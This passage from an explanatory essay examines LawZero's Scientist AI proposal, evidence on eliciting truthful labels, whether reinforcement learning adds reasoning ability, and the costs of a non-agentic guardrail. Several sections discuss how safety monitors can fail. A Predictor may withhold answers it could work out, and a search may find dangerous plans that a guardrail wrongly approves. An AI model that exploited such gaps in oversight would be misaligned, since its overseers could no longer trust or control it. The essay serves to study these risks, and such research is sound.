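Suppose the claims 7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 5 = 13, 6 + 9 = 15 and 6 + 9 = 14 are labelled true, false, true and false. A model that sees any three of them with their labels can guess that the labels mark correct arithmetic and predict the fourth. If the labels are instead true, false, false and true, they follow no such pattern. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 in the first set and 0.5 in the second, the log probabilities sum to −0.6 bits for the first set and −4 bits for the second.

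Labels would also be easy to predict if every claim were labelled "true", so the score subtracts contradictions. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction, such as the rule that two different answers to the same problem can't both be right.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. Starting with entirely wrong labels reduced the final accuracy only moderately, because the search can revise them.

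Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on these labels. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of models trained on other labels:

| Task | Labels from the search | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Telling true claims from common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's rating per pair) | 65.2 |
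| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

The blog task is the most relevant to whether human accuracy limits the model's. Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, while the model reached about 80% without any labels. When Wen and colleagues prompted the model with human labels for 48 training examples, only 53.8% of which were correct, they failed to draw out much of its ability. The model isn't strictly superhuman, since the annotators were not experts in analysing writing style. But a simulation of those annotators would have scored about 60%, so the method evidently found something other than their opinions.

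It is less clear whether the method would work on questions nobody has answered. Many bloggers state their gender, so pretraining text already links writing style to the right answer in the first task. Somebody has already debunked the misconceptions in the second task, so a simulation of a well-informed person would reject them too. Neither task tests the method on questions that every available person gets wrong.

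Wen and colleagues also used the method on a larger scale, to label 5,000 pairs of chatbot replies. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The result suggests that human ratings can often be replaced, but it provides little evidence about non-agentic systems because the assistant had gone through reinforcement learning.

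The method fails when the model doesn't already associate the property people want with the task. Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, designated that one as better, and asked the model to judge quality. The labels were no better than random guesses. This was inevitable because the model had no information about the preference, but it means that the search can find only concepts the model has already learned and connects with the question. Because the method relies on coherence, it also risks entrenching mistakes that agree with each other, as majority-vote training can.

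### When another feature wins

Truth is only one of many properties that could make a set of labels coherent. An earlier method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a signal inside the network that takes opposite values when a claim is followed by "yes" and by "no". A signal for whether the claim is true fits this pattern, but so does a signal for whether a conservative would agree with it. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method can pick up the opinion of a character in the prompt instead of the truth. Wen and colleagues added mutual predictability, which measures how well the labels predict one another, partly to solve this problem, but labels based on a conservative's opinions can also predict one another.

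*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests a range of methods on data chosen to make them fail. In one test, each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt showed a character agreeing with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the character's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model, and so easier to mistake for correctness.

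Their test on political statements is more worrying. Each statement had a fact-checkers' verdict on its accuracy and a political leaning, and the two were unrelated. Every method labelled the statements mostly by leaning when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly every method still did so when the prompt asked about accuracy. The only exceptions combined many separate signals from inside the network. Somebody without the verdicts would have seen consistent labels and had no easy way to tell that they reflected political leaning.

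Two other tests cover situations a guardrail would face. In the first, the methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they would be in practice, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75.

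An approach called easy-to-hard generalization did better. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on labelled claims about which of two numbers is larger. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.87 on the computer commands, so some notion of truth seems to have carried over from arithmetic to security. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.67 and was among the methods that failed to separate accuracy from political leaning.

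The second test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions, but all the methods were about equally confident on both. Combining methods helped with some of these problems but solved none reliably.

Canavan and colleagues did not test the search used by Wen and colleagues, so these results don't directly refute that work. They instead used a method that needs less computation and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. They also left out weak-to-strong methods and had the models answer without writing out their reasoning first. Even with better methods, failures would be hardest to detect on questions for which nobody has labels.

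### Asking in factual form

Scientist AI addresses this problem through how users phrase the question. Contextualization separates "somebody said X" from "X", so a user can ask for the probability of X itself. In the vault example, "the diamond is on the pedestal" would be a latent statement that helps explain the footage, a guard's report and a later insurance claim. The Predictor is a direct translator if that statement refers to the diamond itself, but a human simulator if the statement has come to mean that a viewer would believe the diamond is there, even though its answers are still phrased as facts.

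The approach needs both premises that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues adopt about latent statements. The first is that facts about the world explain the data better than facts about what people say, partly because the world causes most of people's beliefs. But a single fact about opinion, such as "toxicologists think this compound is safe", can also explain many reports.

An example with invented numbers shows what would keep the two apart. Suppose 100 papers call a compound safe and three laboratory measurements indicate that it is toxic. If the single statement "the compound is safe" follows expert opinion, it might give each paper a probability of 0.95 but each measurement only 0.1. The total loss is

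$$100 \times 0.074 + 3 \times 3.32 \approx 17.4 \text{ bits}.$$

If one statement covers what experts believe and another covers whether the compound really is safe, each paper still has a probability of 0.95, and each of the three measurements might now have 0.9. The loss falls by 9.5 bits to 7.9 bits, which justifies the extra statement if it is short enough. All of this reduction comes from the measurements, so without them the records on this compound would give no reason to separate truth from expert opinion.

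The second premise is that the factual form keeps the same meaning in every field, even those such as history or politics, where almost every record states only what somebody said. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that one meaning for all fields is simpler than several. A Predictor that used "true" to mean truth in chemistry but expert opinion in history would need an extra rule for when to switch, and a prior that favours short theories would penalise that rule.

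This argument is reasonable for the ideal posterior, but a network may not find the simplest meaning. Training would reward it for predicting the historical records, which expert opinion predicts very well. Requiring the explanations to include "X is true" gives the Predictor practice with the factual form in every field, but doesn't determine what the words mean.

### Indirect evidence on the two premises

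Krestnikov (2026) tested whether predicting text is enough to make a model favour the truth in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some datasets and followed one false rule for each type of problem in others.

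Krestnikov compared the right answer with all the possible errors together, so that a model that merely copied the training frequencies would score exactly 50%. Comparing the right answer with only one error would exaggerate any preference for truth. For example, such a model might give the right answer a probability of 50% and ten possible errors 5% each, making the right answer more likely than any single error.

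Against random errors, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter networks gave the right answer 59% of this probability, while three smaller sizes showed no preference for the right answer. Against the consistent false rules, no size favoured the right answer. Scores fell below 50%, ranging from 43.5% to 48.8%, mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The networks slightly favoured the right answer over a different kind of false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution. Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference.

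So training can filter out scattered mistakes while leaving a consistent misconception in place. This matters for Scientist AI because experts' shared errors are usually consistent. The experiment did not test Scientist AI's design, however, because the networks had no information about who had written each solution, and nothing else in their data contradicted the false rules. In Scientist AI's data, the output of a calculator program would contradict those rules immediately, but there may be no comparable evidence against an error in history.

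Existing language models provide little evidence about the second premise, because developers usually train them on text with no record of its source. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that these models must distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) provides more relevant evidence. It reports training models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters on documents preceded by their web addresses. Users could then change a model's behaviour by putting a suitable address in front of a prompt.

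This shows that a model can learn to use labels attached to its training text. But tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the labels worked mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A network could likewise treat Scientist AI's factual form as a label for a group of documents that includes instrument readings and theorems. That would be enough to predict more instrument readings, but it would not determine what the form means for a question such as who started a war.

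Canavan and colleagues' probe is perhaps the closest test of the second premise, since it learned to recognize true statements in one field and was then applied to others. It succeeded on computer commands with the larger model and failed on political statements with the smaller one. Canavan and colleagues did not train either model on contextualized data, so the failure may not apply to Scientist AI, but the premise is most doubtful in fields like politics.

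### How researchers could test the factual form

LawZero acknowledges that its assumptions would benefit from stress-testing, but the papers on its *Research* page do not test either premise. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose several tests, including checks that the Predictor's answers respect contradictions and logical consequences. These checks would detect an inconsistent Predictor, but not one that consistently simulates human answers. For example, a doctor in 1980 would have given the same wrong answer in English and in French, blaming ulcers on stress and denying that bacteria were the main cause.

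Their more informative proposal is to use the factual form for kinds of statements that appear in the training data mostly as claims. For example, researchers could remove every direct measurement of melting points from a dataset but keep what people have written about them, including some widely repeated errors, and then ask the Predictor for the melting points in factual form. If it corrected the errors using what it had learned from other measurements, the factual form would have generalized to a field with no verified facts in the training data. If it repeated them, the result would be harder to interpret, since the other measurements might not contain enough information to correct them. Researchers could resolve this ambiguity by comparing the Predictor's answers with the exact posterior in a small artificial world.

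### What a Predictor could leave unsaid

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) conceded that Scientist AI does not solve the problem completely. He could not entirely rule out that the meaning of latent statements would drift, and suggested checking it against their meaning in an ordinary language model. This check would be useful for everyday statements, but less so where the ordinary model itself answers as people would.

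Bengio treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true" if it assigns a statement a probability close to 1, "false" if the probability is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. With enough data and computing, he argues, people can trust "true" and "false", but the Predictor may answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that the Predictor's overconfident errors become rare with enough training. For a margin of 10%, such an error means giving a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%, or below 5% when the posterior gives it more than 10%. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior, so it adds little to that assumption. It also doesn't rule out the Predictor learning "true" as "widely believed", in which case its confident answers could be correct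 about what people believe but wrong about what is true.

Most interesting questions have no certain answer, so for these Bengio asks about the probability itself. For example, even when it is uncertain whether a drug will harm a patient, the data and the prior mathematically determine whether the posterior probability of harm lies between 90% and 95%, so the Predictor could in principle answer that question with confidence.

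Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that a network could contain representations that the Explainer can't express in sentences, so they don't regard ELK as fully resolved. The Predictor can still use such a representation to give an accurate probability, which makes this less of a problem for performance. A doctor could act on a reliable 90% probability that nobody could explain, though a scientist looking for a mechanism would gain much less from it.

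An asymmetry between confident answers and "unknown" may be enough for safety, since a guardrail can block any action whose risk is uncertain, but it seriously limits performance. Bengio says that, in the worst case, the system might report as true only what people would say follows from the data. It would then be honest but no more useful than a very well-read person. Researchers could look for this by asking about theorems proved after the training data end, but an answer of "unknown" would not show whether the Predictor had failed to find the proof or had found it and left it out.

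## How much ability is lost by giving up goals and actions?

A system without goals has to leave experiments to people, and it may also be worse at thinking. The best-known argument that it would think less well is in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay by the pseudonymous Gwern. The essay responds to Karnofsky's proposal for AI that makes plans but leaves people to carry them out.

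### Why tools might turn into agents

Part of the argument for letting AI systems act on their own is economic, because human supervision takes time. If human review takes up half the time spent on each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed of trading. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided the games.

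Gwern also argues that agents reason better. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best possible agent must answer at least as well as the best possible tool. This is true if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, but it doesn't show how large the difference is.

The more concrete part of the argument is that a network can learn better by choosing which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to study, what new data to collect and what to try. Suppose a robot arm has to learn to grip a cup from a record of random movements. A grip takes a long sequence of precise movements, so the record will probably contain no successes. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it. Records of experts at work are also incomplete. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a network trained on these records may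 not learn what follows one.

Much of this doesn't require goals in LawZero's sense. Today's language models already use a mechanism called attention to focus on parts of their input, and they learn to do so by minimizing log loss on fixed text. A network that attends to the alibis in a murder mystery has no preference about what happens in the world. Unlike predictors, agents make choices and then observe the results in the outside world, such as when they choose which page to fetch or which experiment to run.

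Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* answers the economic point by arguing, in Gwern's summary, that narrow tools will win in the market even though agency has benefits. The general-purpose agents that companies now sell are evidence against that forecast. But Drexler never dismissed agents, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as taking the importance of concerns about them for granted. It also argues that anyone who can build a safe general AI could probably build an unsafe agent with the same methods, so this danger is not specific to tools.

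LawZero's answer is to move choices about searching and tool use out of the network and into a scaffold, separate code that it says people can audit. For a question about a drug's side effects, the scaffold might list ten papers, ask the Predictor how much each is likely to change the answer, fetch the most promising one, add it to the context and ask again. Training doesn't reward the Predictor for which paper the scaffold fetches. But the scaffold doesn't improve with practice, whereas a model rewarded for thousands of successful searches might find strategies that no programmer would think of. How serious this drawback is depends on what reinforcement learning teaches.

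### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. It measures pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt at each, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

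Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on a set of school mathematics problems, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained model.

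If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more frequent, better sampling might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales, which makes likely answers much likelier. Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but the result can differ. Suppose opening A leads to one solution with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of the openings (0.4 and 0.6) favours B by 0.36 to 0.16, whereas squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions favours A, which leads to the likeliest solution, by 0.16 to 0.12.

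Nobody can calculate these powers for every possible answer. Karan and Du's program instead rewrites an answer repeatedly from a random point onwards, and tends to keep versions that the model finds likelier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
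| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, low temperature alone gave two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and the new sampling method gave 87% of it, without rewards, labels or further training. The new method needed about nine times as many tokens per answer. The programming result overstates the method's advantage, because the model trained with reinforcement learning was trained only on mathematics. The findings are still encouraging for non-agentic systems, because a scaffold could do the sampling.

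Experiments in 2026 mostly confirm the pattern for short training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate by 2.1 points when it had one attempt, but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% when it had 64. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 school mathematics problems after training that it had failed before, but the base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement was in formatting. But when training continued for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper calls a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

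Standard training may also hide new skills. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model usually makes only eight attempts at each problem in training. If one of the eight succeeds, the model will almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so further practice on it can't raise the 256-attempt success rate but does narrow the range of the model's answers. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, their 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on two harder benchmarks barely changed with one attempt (37.3% to 37.7%) but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

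During the same training, the model gained the ability to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that controlling the order of the problems can take training beyond the base model's abilities.

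A model learns little from reinforcement learning on problems it almost never solves. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, eight attempts have a 0.8% chance of including a success. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) start from an expert's solution and replace parts of it with text the model is more likely to produce, while keeping the solution correct. They then train the model to predict the rewritten solution. This rivalled reinforcement learning and often did less damage to the model's existing skills. So prediction can also teach new skills, but it requires existing solutions, which count as human annotation if people write them for the purpose.

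Reinforcement learning may help more when a model can use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and questions that needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts per question, each with up to five rounds of searching, the model solved 77 of 100 questions before reinforcement learning and 81 after it. A copy trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved 73. On mathematics without tools, reinforcement learning made no difference.

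The gain over the starting model, five questions won and one lost, is weak evidence because chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. The advantage over imitation, nine questions to one, is stronger evidence. According to Zhai and colleagues, most of the improvement came from how the model used the pages it found rather than from what it searched for. A predictor trained to read evidence well might therefore get some of the same benefit without any reward for searching.

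Even if reinforcement learning taught nothing new, the reliability it adds would matter. A model that is right once in 50 attempts is useful only if something can recognise the right answer. Yue and colleagues found a gap of more than 40 points between the base model's pass@256 and the trained models' success at one attempt, so a perfect judge could greatly improve the base model's results. Scientist AI's Predictor might serve as the judge, but it would have to be very accurate. Suppose 2% of the answers are right and the judge approves 90% of those. If it also approves 1% of the wrong answers, about 65% of the approved answers will be right. If it approves 5% of the wrong answers, only about 27% will be right.

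Training a model to act can also make it worse at predicting. In *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), Margaret Li and colleagues found that chatbots trained on human feedback were worse than their own base models at predicting ordinary documents. They suggest that the chatbots write coherently by committing in advance to certain phrases. If documents begin in one of two ways equally often, a predictor that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, while a model that gives one of them 0.95 has an average loss of 2.2 bits. The kind of reward matters, though, since the forecasting model that Turtel and colleagues rewarded for low log loss became a better predictor. Li and colleagues' finding gives LawZero a reason besides safety to keep prediction and action separate.

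*What Broke & Why* still describes the effect of reinforcement learning as "a live argument in the field". For small models doing mathematics, the evidence favours the view that it mostly makes existing skills more reliable, though longer or better-targeted training can add some new ones. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o despite a similar pretraining loss. Some of that gap comes from o3's longer reasoning, but the gap still suggests that reinforcement learning adds more at a leading company than it did in the small experiments.

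### What the mathematics of 2026 can show

In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The result is superhuman, because generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture. But a finished proof reads the same whether it came from one long answer, the best of a million attempts or an agent that ran calculations for weeks, so readers can't tell from it how much of the work the underlying network did.

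DeepMind's AlphaProof, an earlier and well-documented system, shows how many parts can contribute to a result. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. A language model suggested steps, a search program explored combinations of them, and a proof checker rejected invalid ones. Reinforcement learning made the system more likely to choose successful steps, and during the contest it also practised on variations of the contest problems. Some solutions took up to three days.

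Search and checking can achieve a lot without goals in the outside world. If a base model has one chance in 10,000 of writing a correct proof, 50,000 attempts will include a correct one 99% of the time, and the checker will find it. But if a proof takes 100 steps and the model gets each right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in $10^{30}$. A search that could recognise the right step each time would need to try only about 200 steps, but a checker can confirm only that a step is valid, not that it helps complete the proof. The search therefore also needs an estimate of whether a partial proof can be finished. AlphaProof learned to make this estimate from its own successes and failures, and a Predictor might learn to do so from records of proof attempts.

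The results show that a system containing a language model can surpass every mathematician at some problems. Pretraining probably contributed, since OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics as their base models' loss fell. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence that a predictor alone could have found it. Testing that would require running the same base model with and without reinforcement learning, giving both versions the same tools, checker and number of attempts. Success in mathematics also would not automatically carry over to medicine, where no program can check the answers.

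### What LawZero's rules cost

Some of Scientist AI's limits come from its safety rules and not from prediction itself:

| Rule | Ability lost | What reduces the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training never rewards the effects of the Predictor's answers | Improving from feedback while in use | Developers can add observed outcomes to the data for a later training run |
| The scaffold withholds risky answers | Some correct answers never reach the user | A looser threshold, at greater risk |
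| Public users may not ask how agents would behave | Forecasts of elections, markets and court rulings | The rule applies only to the public version |
| The Predictor keeps no memory between questions | Building on its earlier work | The scaffold can include earlier results in the context |

The delay in learning matters most in fast-changing fields. If developers retrained the Predictor once a year, an outbreak that began just after training would be nearly a year old before the network learned from it, although the scaffold could supply recent reports with each question. Ordinary language models have a similar problem, and in a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said Scientist AI could use whatever solutions other researchers find. The limitation specific to LawZero's rules is that developers can't train the Predictor towards answers that turned out well for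 users.

Withheld answers could become a bigger problem the longer the system runs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk allowance among the answers. If the designers let the log-odds of a disaster rise by 1 in total and share this equally among 1,000 answers, each answer may raise the odds by only 0.1%. With a million answers, the limit is 0.0001%. No Predictor is likely to estimate risks that finely, so the scaffold would have to withhold almost any answer with a hint of risk. They mention alternatives, such as resetting the allowance at intervals, but leave the details to future work.

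### Building an agent from the Predictor

Bengio doesn't expect people to settle for a system that only answers questions. He told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agent. The scaffold would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and to cause harm, then choose an effective action whose risk is low enough. The Predictor would learn about actions from records of any agent's actions and their results, instead of from rewards for its own successes.

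Such an agent could run experiments, choose what to read and work through long tasks without waiting for a person. This would remove most of the limits Gwern describes, but perhaps not the gap in the records. An agent that learns from other agents' experience may get into situations they never faced, and it would have to record its own failures and wait for the next training run to learn from them.

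The published safety theorem does not cover this agent. Bengio says the same kind of mathematics can be extended to agents, but the July 2026 paper does not include that extension.

An agent also makes the guardrail's errors much more dangerous. Wrongly approving one in 1,000 dangerous actions may be tolerable when dangerous proposals are rare. But a search that considers 10,000 dangerous plans will find about ten that the guardrail approves, and if one of them looks best for the user's goal, the scaffold will choose it. Bengio's solution is to use one network both to propose actions and to estimate harm, and to train it to avoid proposing actions whose harm it can't estimate reliably. That could work if the network recognises where its estimates are unreliable, but a blind spot could affect both the proposals and the check on them.

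Doing nothing is also less safe for an agent than for a question-answering system, which can usually withhold an answer without harm. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new computer can't simply stop. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note that an agent needs a cautious default action for such cases, which somebody would have to design for each kind of task.

### Could it arrive in time to compete?

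Even a safe and capable agent would have little effect if companies had already built superhuman agents by other means. Bengio says the agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models. He also says training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would cost billions, far more than LawZero has. Using a Scientist AI of equal ability only to monitor an existing agent would roughly double the cost of computing.

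Bengio's main reply is that the method could use existing architectures, hardware and raw data, with a different training objective and a different presentation of the data. LawZero could also continue training an existing model in this way, which is much cheaper, and release a guardrail that reduces risk while work on the agent continues. But he concedes that the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, so they do not cover the version that could arrive soon.

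Bengio also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power, because explicit reasoning about causes should help it in unfamiliar situations. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it gave better results. Bengio answered that competition leaves companies little attention for a different approach, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. His answer is plausible, but it doesn't show that the method is better.

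LawZero plans to compare the two approaches directly, using models with fewer than 10 billion parameters trained on the same data. Comparing against existing models may be harder. Bengio says most open-weight models LawZero has tried score lower on benchmarks after even a little further training of any kind, probably because they had overfitted the tests. A drop in score after training on Scientist AI's objective might therefore not be caused by that objective.

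If Scientist AI turns out to be as capable as agents, a company could gain safety just by paying for a new training run. If it is weaker, competition will push companies to keep their existing agents unless governments require something safer. Bengio argues that governments would find it much easier to do so once someone had shown how to build competent AI safely.
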